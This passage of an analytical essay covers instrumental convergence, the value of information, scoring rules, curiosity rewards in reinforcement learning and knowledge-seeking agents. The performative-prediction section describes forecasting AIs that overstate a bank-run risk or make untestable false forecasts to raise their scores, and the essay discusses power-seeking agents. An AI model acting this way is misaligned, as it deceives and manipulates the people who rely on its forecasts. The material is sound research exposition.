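Tarsney admits that one option rarely includes all the possibilities of another, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. A looser measure of power treats outcomes as interchangeable, ranking one branch above another if its lotteries would include the other's after some relabelling of outcomes. This measure is only weakly convergent, but it becomes strictly convergent if the relabelled set must lie strictly inside the larger one.

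However, no ranking can cover every choice. Tarsney proves this with a pair of branches, illustrated here with ten outcomes. On one branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

| | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
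| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The three conditions do not determine which kind of agent is more common, so they do not determine which choice is more likely. Any ranking that predicts random agents' choices must therefore leave some pairs of branches unranked.

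The same applies to choices between sources of information. Blackwell's ordering does not rank the alarm-prone sensor against the reticent one, because each is better for some decisions. Someone who knows only that an agent has goals can predict that it would accept either sensor for free, but not which it would prefer or whether it would give up anything to get one.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This is because almost every agent would prefer such power to most alternatives. Instrumental convergence would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

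### Is the result trivial?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that some claims about instrumental convergence are true only because of how people define power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect candles. The objection seems to apply to free information too.

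Tarsney has two replies. The first is that the results predict that agents will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power, which doesn't follow from the definition. The second is that the results bring several separate claims about survival, information and resources under one explanation. The first reply is convincing for the unlabelled buttons, where every agent with a preference would accept some small risk to get the labels. It is weaker for the 80% lamp, since 82% of the random agents in the table would accept no risk. The second reply shows that information belongs on the list of convergent goals, but only under the same idealised conditions.

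Gallow's other argument is a stronger objection to the forecast about data. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because of the time it takes and the chance of failure. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its own mind would only delay the delivery.

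The two also disagree about what counts as an outcome. In Tarsney's model, an agent that looks at the lamp and then replaces the pump reaches the same outcome as one that replaces it without looking. Gallow argues that real agents may care about what they do along the way. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work. If agents can care about anything of this kind, then every available act is the single best choice under infinitely many possible sets of desires. Tarsney accepts that this rules out absolute convergence, but suggests that weak and strict convergence may still hold, because a random agent is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it. This seems right, although strong likes and dislikes of this kind would push the odds back towards even.

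In calculations with random desires, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, but none towards cognitive enhancement. Gallow suggests that enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Tarsney treats enhancement as a way of acquiring information, assuming that the agent can still do everything it could have done before.

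A more basic problem is that real agents don't have random goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is based on counting how many rearrangements of an agent's values favour keeping its options open. An agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad also imagines replacing an agent's "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With enough of these states, the same counting method would predict that most agents choose to enter the network. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the states are all much alike, but then the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to what it will do. Tarsney's model has a similar weakness. It treats all outcomes symmetrically, so it can overstate the appeal of information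 that only helps an agent choose between trivially different outcomes.

Tarsney does not claim that the goals of future AI agents will resemble a random draw. Engineers usually know what objective they trained a system on, so a diagram is the better starting point when one is available. But the goal a system learns may differ from that objective. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys and that also learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This agent would want to know the location of a spare key, even though that information would have no value in a diagram with opened chests as the utility.

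## Systems rewarded for accurate prediction

The pump operator has only two options and can therefore ignore most information. A forecaster can report any probability from 0 to 1, so information that shifts its credence even slightly can change its report. Whether that information is valuable depends on how the forecaster's reward is calculated.

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probabilities it reports and what then happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its true credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. For example, the quadratic rule penalises the forecaster by the squared difference between its report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the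 actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) points out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss used to train large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

Strict propriety gives a positive value to every signal that might change the forecast. The expected score of any fixed report, such as 0.3, is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's credence. The best achievable score is the upper edge of all these lines, like the operator's curve. Under a strictly proper rule, each line touches the edge only where the credence equals the report, so the edge bends everywhere. If H is the height of the edge and X is the forecaster's credence after seeing the signal, the signal is worth

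E[H(X)] − H(E[X]),

as Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, express it. This is the same gap as for the operator's curve, but without straight stretches it is zero only if the signal is certain to leave the credence unchanged.

Under the logarithmic rule, the value of a reading is its expected information gain. An honest forecaster's expected score is Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s), the negative of its uncertainty in bits. With a credence of 0.3 in a fault, the expected score is −0.881. After a reading from the 60% sensor, it averages −0.857, so the reading is worth about 0.024 bits.

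| Accuracy of the sensor | Value for the repair decision | Value under the quadratic rule, times 100 | Value under the logarithmic rule, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.024 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 6.7 | 0.236 |
| 100% | 18 | 21 | 0.881 |

The quadratic column also applies to the operator who can turn the pump down by any fraction, because that operator's costs are a quadratic score multiplied by 100.

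The value of repeated readings also follows a more consistent pattern under the logarithmic rule. For the repair decision, the third reading from the 80% sensor adds more than the second, whereas under the logarithmic rule the first three add 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 bits. Under this rule, when errors are independent given the pump's condition, each further reading adds no more than the one before, and the total value of all readings can't exceed the forecaster's initial uncertainty of 0.881 bits.

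A system rewarded for accurate prediction still has an incentive to gather only information that bears on the questions it is scored on. A table of strangers' shoe sizes is as useless to a pump forecaster as it was to the walker. But a language model is scored during training on text about almost everything, so very little text is irrelevant to its score.

The philosopher Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem in 1997 for agents that value accuracy for its own sake. The result is compatible with strict propriety, although Pettigrew notes that the two can seem to conflict. Under strict propriety, an agent expects its current credences to be more accurate than any other particular set. It can still expect learning to improve on them, because a plan to learn leads to different credences in different states rather than to a single alternative set.

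### How strong the incentive is

Strict propriety guarantees that the value of information is positive, but the value may be small. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that any proper rule becomes strictly proper when mixed with an arbitrarily small amount of a strictly proper one. The expected gain in the forecaster's score can therefore be too small to cover the cost of a signal.

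*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst must forecast whether a project will succeed. The analyst initially puts the probability of success at 1/2 and can buy an assessment that will move it to 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose a threshold rule pays 1 if the report is on the correct side of 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The assessment raises the chance of being paid from 1/2 to 3/4, so it is worth 0.25. Under a quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 1, it is worth only 0.0625. If the assessment costs 0.1, the analyst would therefore buy it under the threshold rule but not under the quadratic rule, even though only the quadratic rule is strictly proper.

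The quadratic rule has the advantage of rewarding small improvements too. If the assessment would move the analyst's credence from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95, it would be worth 0.0025 under the quadratic rule and nothing under the threshold rule. A designer who wants a forecaster to do research therefore has to consider which signals are available as well as whether the rule is strictly proper.

Risk aversion also changes the incentive. In Liu and Saona's example, a moderately risk-averse analyst will pay slightly more under the threshold rule, up to about 0.263, but the amount falls towards zero as risk aversion becomes extreme.

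### Who can act on the incentive

A forecaster with a search tool can act on this incentive, unlike a model fitted to a fixed dataset, which never chooses its data. If the forecaster receives a reward of 10 for each bit of expected improvement in its score and a penalty of 0.5 for each query, it would request a reading from the 80% sensor, which is worth 2.4, but not from the 60% sensor, which is worth 0.24. The second and third readings from the 80% sensor, worth 1.6 and 1.2, would also be worth requesting.

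Whether a real model behaves this way depends partly on what its training rewarded. Training will favour useful searches if developers score the forecasts a model makes after searching, and use those scores to train its choice of queries as well as its answers. If they train the model only on fixed text and add the search tool afterwards, training never rewarded a search. The model may still search sensibly, perhaps because its training text describes people doing so, but its training loss gives no direct reason to expect it.

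### The selection loop

A pipeline can accumulate data even if nothing inside it has an incentive to. Consider a pipeline that follows this procedure:

1. Train a model on the current data and measure its validation loss, which is its average loss on examples kept out of training.
2. Add a candidate source, train again and measure the loss again.
3. Keep the source if the loss fell, and drop it otherwise.
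4. Repeat with the next candidate.

After a year, this pipeline may hold a huge amount of data because of its rule for keeping sources, which may be a simple rule that an engineer wrote. An outside observer may think the pipeline wants data, although the training step only fits a model to the data supplied and the selection step only compares two numbers.

The loop is a poor imitation of an agent that maximises expected utility, because it keeps useless data whenever random variation between training runs happens to produce a lower loss with it. Two runs rarely end with exactly the same loss, even on equally good data. If the pipeline retrains both versions for every comparison and the random differences are symmetric, it will keep about half of the worthless sources it tests.

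The pipeline can also reject data that an agent would want. Two sources may be useful only in combination, such as the first of two coin tosses and a report of whether the tosses match. If the pipeline tests them one at a time, neither lowers the loss, so it drops both.

A cost term makes the loop more selective. The pipeline then keeps a source only if it lowers the loss by more than λc, where c is the source's cost and λ converts that cost into units of loss. This excludes sources with tiny benefits, which the pipeline would otherwise accept, and many of those that would pass by luck. If the remaining candidates offer less and less, the pipeline eventually stops adding them.

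The cost term doesn't remove sources that are no longer useful. Suppose a weather company adds phone location data, which lowers the loss by 0.020 at a cost equivalent to 0.005. It later adds a radar feed containing most of the same information. Dropping the phone data would now raise the loss by only 0.001, but the loop tests only new candidates, so the company keeps the phone data indefinitely.

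A removal step fixes this by retraining without each existing source and dropping any that no longer justifies its cost. The pipeline has to remove sources one at a time and retest the rest after each removal, because two duplicate sources each look dispensable while the other is present, and dropping both would lose the information.

### How loss falls as data grows

Researchers often describe how a model's loss depends on the amount of training data with a curve of the form

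L(D) = E + B × D^(−β).

D is the amount of data, which in language modelling is usually measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain if a model of the same size had unlimited data. The other term is the reducible loss, and β sets how fast it falls as D grows.

In the 2022 Chinchilla study, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve that also included a term for model size. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives their value of β as 0.28. At that value, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by about 18% (2^(−0.28) ≈ 0.82), and halving the reducible loss takes about 12 times as much data.

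More recent estimates of β vary a lot. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the 2022 data and found a β of about 0.37. When each model size was fitted separately, most values were between 0.3 and 0.6. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two sets of language-model training runs and found 0.24 for one and 0.31 for the other. Outside language, *Predict before you train* reports 0.06 for a particle-physics model, and *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports 0.57 for a model trained on data from about 200 million cells.

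| Fit | β | Cut in reducible loss from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics (*Predict before you train*) | 0.06 | 4% | about 120,000 times as much |
| Language, first set of runs (Videau and colleagues) | 0.24 | 15% | 18 times |
| Language, 2022 fit | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Language, second set of runs (Videau and colleagues) | 0.31 | 19% | 9 times |
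| Language, refit of the 2022 data (Barkeshli and colleagues) | 0.37 | 22% | 7 times |
| Single cells (*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*) | 0.57 | 33% | 3.4 times |

The particle-physics figure is especially uncertain because the runs don't determine E. If E is above zero, β could be as high as about 0.09, in which case halving the reducible loss would take roughly 2,000 times as much data instead of 120,000.

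Leaving E out of the formula is a more general problem. Barkeshli and colleagues find that doing so can lower the estimated exponents by more than half. The omission also makes a very large dataset look more useful than it is, because a curve without a floor never levels off.

These curves can be used to work out when to stop collecting. Suppose each unit of loss costs the developer v and each unit of data costs p. The developer wants to minimise

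v × (E + B × D^(−β)) + p × D.

At the minimum, the last unit of data saves exactly what it costs:

v × β × B × D^(−β−1) = p,

which gives the best amount of data:

D* = (vβB / p)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 0.28, a tenfold fall in the price of data raises the best amount about sixfold, so total spending falls by about 40%. If β is 1, the formula gives the 1/√p rule that held for estimating a pump's rate of wear. The best amount is finite at any positive price but grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

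Training on more data always costs something, even if the text is free, because the model has to process it. Barkeshli and colleagues give the usual approximation that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token.

The best amount of data also depends on the model. Videau and colleagues find that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the Chinchilla formula allows, since that formula simply adds their separate effects. They propose

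L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

where N is the number of parameters. Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula, but their main fits put k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. With k below 1, an extra token lowers the loss by more in a larger model. A developer who builds larger models may therefore find it worthwhile to collect data that a smaller model did not justify.

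### When more data makes a model worse

All these formulas assume that more data lowers the loss, so they can't show when it does harm. They apply to more data of the same general kind, but a new source may be much worse than the existing ones.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a certain make of pump is faulty. The true rate is 30%. The developer has 100 reliable inspection records and can add 900 from a careless contractor, who records the wrong condition 20% of the time. On average, the contractor's records will show a fault rate of

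0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

A simple training procedure that pools all 1,000 records produces an estimate of about 0.37. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss above the minimum is the estimate's average squared error. This excess is 0.0021 with the reliable records alone and about 0.0054 with all 1,000, so using ten times as much data makes it about two and a half times as large.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about an agent that conditionalises on what it sees and so would take into account how likely the contractor is to make mistakes. The contractor's records contain useful information, but the simple procedure doesn't correct for their errors. If the developer knows the 20% error rate, corrects for it and weights the two sets of records by their precision, the excess loss falls to about 0.0005, a quarter of what it was without the contractor's records.

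Adding poor data also reduces what a model can learn from the rest when its training budget is limited. If the model can process only a fixed number of documents, each poor document takes the place of a better one.

Data can also reduce accuracy through bad luck. Pettigrew gives the example of someone whose credences are 10% for sun, 40% for wind and 50% for rain, when the weather is in fact sunny. The person learns, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy, and their credences become 20% for sun and 80% for wind. Their accuracy falls from 0.593 to 0.573 on a quadratic measure where 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the theorem, as is the lamp showing red on a sound pump.

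The selection loop would usually reject the contractor's records if its validation examples came from reliable inspections, but it would probably accept them if those examples came from the contractor. The pipeline would then score the model against a fault rate of 38%, and adding the bad records would bring the model's estimate closer to that figure.

### Making the target easier to predict

A forecaster can also improve its score by changing the outcome it is trying to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a prediction "performative" if it can influence the outcome. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to choose another road. The paper credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept for predictive models.

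Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers withdraw money partly because of the forecast. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would be accurate, and announcing 10% would leave the bank fairly safe. But under the logarithmic rule, the AI gets its highest expected score by announcing about 97%, which overstates the risk and makes the actual probability of a run about 94%. That score is −0.36 bits, compared with −0.47 for announcing 10%.

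This can happen under any strictly proper rule. A small misstatement barely lowers the forecaster's expected score, because the score is flat at its peak, where the forecast is accurate. But the misstatement moves the outcome roughly in proportion to its size, so the forecaster can usually gain from it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the highest expected score is almost never accurate unless it is 0 or 1. If a question has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design rules that bring the best report as close to accuracy as they like, but they prove that no rule can do this for questions with more outcomes.

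One proposed remedy is Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues analyse using a causal influence diagram. A biased coin toss determines whether people read each answer. If they do, the system gets a reward of zero whatever it said. Otherwise, it is rewarded for accuracy. The system therefore can't increase its reward by influencing people through its answer, because nobody reads the answers that earn rewards. This also means that those answers can't be used, and the method works only for questions whose true answers eventually become known.

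Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead proposes scoring rules combined with audits that penalise experts for manipulation.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider forecasts that are conditional on how people respond. For example, a forecaster might give two forecasts of Covid-19 cases, one if the government imposes social distancing and one if it doesn't. If the forecasts affect cases only through the government's choice, there is always a correct pair. However, they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward that pair.

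A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may benefit from making a false forecast if it can influence which of its forecasts gets tested. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of leading to a surge in cases and another has a 99% chance. Honest forecasts would lead the government to choose the safer policy, and the forecaster's expected score would be −1 bit. If the forecaster instead claims that the safer policy makes a surge certain, the government chooses the other one. The forecaster then expects to score about −0.08 bits, and nobody tests its false claim. One solution from Boeken and colleagues ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision maker. Another scores the forecast using an unbiased estimate of its distance from the actual probabilities.

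### Hidden incentives

The newspaper's AI deliberately chooses the forecast with the best consequences for its score. Most trained predictors don't plan like this, but a selection process around them can have a similar effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could improve its performance by acting in a certain way but behaves as if it couldn't. They worried that changing the training method could expose such incentives even if the reward stayed the same.

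In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest immediate loss. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. An ordinary training algorithm that reduced only the current loss almost never exploited this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current accuracy to make later rounds easier. Each learner still trained only on its current loss, but the replacement step favoured learners that happened to have made their own later rounds easier.

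Another test used a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The learner was supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm without any outer selection also produced it in three of five runs. That algorithm tended to repeat its previous action, so it associated cooperating with the higher rewards that followed earlier cooperation. Removing the selection process therefore doesn't guarantee that these incentives stay hidden.

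Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which articles users will click. Showing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users whose interests the recommender neglects gradually leave. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and more. After a few hundred steps, the simulated service typically had only one type of user left. Because these feedback effects were built into the simulation, it shows that selection through population-based training can amplify them, but doesn't measure how large they are on real platforms.

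One defence was to rotate learners among several copies of the environment so that a learner's influence mostly benefited its competitors. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

These experiments support the account of the selection loop only by analogy, because they select learners rather than data sources. They also suggest how much the choice of validation data matters. Testing on a fixed set of past examples can't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because the model can't change them, but measuring accuracy on live users can, even if the engineers intended only to select better data.

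Influence can also reduce the value of further data. Once the newspaper's AI has made a bank run 94% likely, perfect information about whether the run will happen is worth only about a third of a bit to anyone forecasting it, compared with nearly one bit at the accurate forecast of 60%. The AI might still have an incentive to gather data about what makes depositors panic, so a reward for accuracy does not by itself determine whether a system will gather more information or make the world more predictable.

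## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It can't find out about actions it never takes, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. An agent may explore because it expects the information to raise its later reward, or because its designers have added a reward for novelty. Good's theorem helps explain exploration only when the agent expects to use what it learns.

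### Exploring for the sake of later reward

A Bayes-adaptive planner assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in, and accounts for how each possible result of an action would change those probabilities. Exploring is valuable to this planner because, like the pump operator who reads the lamp, it can use what it learns to choose better actions. But the planner gives up reward while it explores.

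The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and treats simpler ones as more likely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI implicitly settles how much to explore. It has no separate exploration rule and picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which such a planner stops exploring. Retold with buttons, a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent has a credence of 1/4 that the risky button works from the start and 1/2 that it never will. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the agent values a plan by its weighted average reward. Always pressing the safe button is worth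 0.5. Trying the risky button once at the start, and staying with it only if it works, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

So the agent should explore. But if it tries the risky button at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the button will never work is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. It therefore presses the safe button from then on, even though the risky one might start working at step 200. Exploration also depends on the agent's patience, since the single early try is better than never trying only if the discount factor, 0.9 here, is above 2/3.

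Planning like this is practical only for small problems. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the methods with formal guarantees assume a limited set of distinct states and actions, so most systems for larger problems rely on cruder methods, such as adding random noise to the agent's actions. They rarely work when the reward is many steps away, so designers turned to curiosity bonuses.

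### Rewards for novelty

A curiosity bonus is an intrinsic reward that the agent receives in addition to the task's reward, or instead of it. It can make information worth gathering even if no decision depends on that information. For example, the pump sensor that is right 60% of the time has no value for the repair decision, but it provides about 0.024 bits of information about the pump. If a designer adds a bonus of 100 per bit, a reading earns the agent 2.4, so the agent will pay 2 for one, which is a loss of 2 under the original costs.

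The simplest bonus equals 1/n or 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a state. Counting visits works badly for images because almost every image is new in some detail, so researchers have developed bonuses that measure novelty in other ways.

**Prediction error.** Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward the agent when it fails to predict what its action will lead to:

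i = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers summarising it, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the size of the bonus. The summary comes from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. Leaves moving in a breeze don't help the network infer the action, so the summary should omit them and the agent should get no bonus for watching them.

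**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. One, f, has random weights that never change. The other, f̂, learns to imitate f on the observations x that the agent has made. The bonus is the error of the imitation:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The imitation of f is less accurate for observations unlike those the agent has already made, so the error measures novelty even though the outputs of f are meaningless in themselves.

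**Information gain.** Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME, rewards the agent for changes in its beliefs about how the environment works. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of its model of the environment, the total reward is

r + η × D_KL[p(θ | history and new observation) ‖ p(θ | history)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new credences are from the old ones. Its average over the possible observations is the expected information gain. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible, so VIME approximates it with a neural network that has a probability distribution for each weight.

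### What curious agents did in games

Pathak and colleagues tested their bonus in a maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for reaching a vest at least 270 steps away. An agent without the bonus never learned to reach the vest, while one with the bonus learned to reach it every time. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early kept it in parts of the game it could already predict.

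Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, which would have revealed something about the goal, since staying alive earns a high score in many games. The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features learned as in Pathak and colleagues' method, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

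These results are easy to overinterpret because, as Burda and colleagues point out, game designers put new things where they want players to go, so curiosity and the score tend to reward similar behaviour. Even so, in a few games the curious agent did worse than a random one. In a warehouse or an office, many new things are irrelevant to the job, so rewarding curiosity may help less there.

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart and the route to them is full of deadly obstacles. The well-known Atari agent DQN had scored 0% of the human average on it. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues trained most agents on about two billion frames of play, with these average final scores on three games:

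| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Bonus for error in predicting the next state | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| RND bonus | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

One longer run found all 24 rooms of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 17,500. Most runs did not complete the level. To complete it, the agent must save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward. The novelty bonus was too small to outweigh the reward the agent would lose by waiting. A Bayes-adaptive planner with suitable beliefs would have valued the keys for what they could unlock later.

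Later agents scored much higher. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to predict its own learned summaries of future observations and used the prediction error as the bonus. With a larger training set-up, the agent outscored humans on all ten of the hardest Atari games to explore, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These Atari tests left out the random repetition of actions that Burda and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The same method reached human level on most of eight difficult tasks in a simulated 3D world, where earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress.

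### The noisy television

In the table, the agent rewarded for failing to predict the next state did worse on Montezuma's Revenge than an agent with no bonus. The game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It learned to go back and forth between them, collecting a bonus for uncertainty that more experience couldn't remove.

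Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen showing static and never stops watching. For example, if an agent knows that a coin is fair, each flip has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, however many flips the agent has seen, but it learns nothing about the coin. If it doesn't know the coin's bias and starts out considering every bias equally likely, it does learn about the bias from the flips. In the table, half of the flips so far are assumed to be heads.

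| Flips already seen | Surprise of the next flip, in bits | Expected information gain about the bias, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |

An agent rewarded for surprise has as much incentive to flip a fair coin the thousandth time as the first, because each outcome remains unpredictable. If the agent is instead rewarded for information gain, it soon has a reason to do something else, because further flips teach it less and less about the coin's odds.

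Pathak and colleagues' features remove some of this noise. In one Doom test, they replaced 40% of the screen with static, and their agent still learned to reach the vest every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. But the features leave out only what the agent can't influence. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed its channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both learned and random features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

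RND avoids the problem differently, by having the second network predict a fixed function of what the agent sees. This target contains no randomness, even if the agent's surroundings do. OpenAI, where Burda worked, described RND as immune to noisy televisions. That seems slightly too strong, because each screen of static is a new image, and the bonus will fade only if the second network can generalise from the static it has seen to static it hasn't.

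### Which bonuses run out

A bonus that runs out gives an agent a reason to stop observing something, while one that doesn't can keep it there indefinitely. Suppose an agent keeps flipping the coin of unknown bias, which turns out to be fair:

| Bonus | What one more flip earns after n flips |
|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√n or 1/n, which falls towards zero |
| Surprise | About 1 bit, however large n is |
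| RND | Close to zero, once the network has learned what both faces look like |
| Information gain | About 0.72/n bits, which falls towards zero |
| Information gain divided by its recent median | Roughly constant |

The last row describes VIME as Houthooft and colleagues implemented it. They divide each gain by the median of recent gains to keep the bonus on a steady scale. If an agent has recently only flipped the coin, the gain from another flip is close to that median, so the bonus is about as large after 1,000 flips as after ten. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the rescaling is harmless because the differences between gains disappear once the agent has fully learned the model, but the bonus may not fade before then. BYOL-Explore has a similar feature, since it can reward only errors above their recent average, and some errors usually are.

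The total information gained from flipping a coin of unknown bias may have no limit, even though the gain from each flip shrinks. The first 100 flips have an expected information gain of about 2.7 bits, and each later doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit. If there were only a finite number of possible biases, the total could never exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. An agent can also move on to objects it hasn't yet examined, so a bonus that runs out for each object can still keep it gathering data for a very long time if there are enough objects.

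Training can suffer when the curiosity bonus runs out. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on the third, using only the curiosity bonus both times. On the third level, the agent reached a point it couldn't get past, the bonus fell almost to zero, and its skill decayed. The average distance it covered was 319 before the extra training and 98 after it.

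Burda and colleagues noticed a more worrying pattern in RND agents. Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that this happens because dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they are rare in the agent's experience.

### Agents whose final goal is knowledge

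In most of these systems, curiosity is meant to help with a task. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, rather than to earn rewards chosen by somebody else. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that one motive was to avoid relying on an arbitrary reward, since knowledge is an objective quantity given a fixed set of possible environments and the agent's initial credences.

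The noisy-television problem also affects knowledge-seeking agents. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers observations it can't predict, with an information-seeking agent, which prefers observations that will change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Both work in environments without randomness, but in random ones, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in. The information-seeking agent, from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

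Knowledge-seeking agents value information for its own sake, so no theorem is needed to predict that they will seek it. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, such an agent doesn't have to weigh exploration against any other goal. It would check the warning lamp on a pump that nobody intended to repair, but a second copy of a file it had already read would be worthless to it.

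A knowledge-seeking agent may also have instrumental goals. Orseau and colleagues show that such an agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense because a trapped agent can learn very little.

### Exploring enough to come to harm

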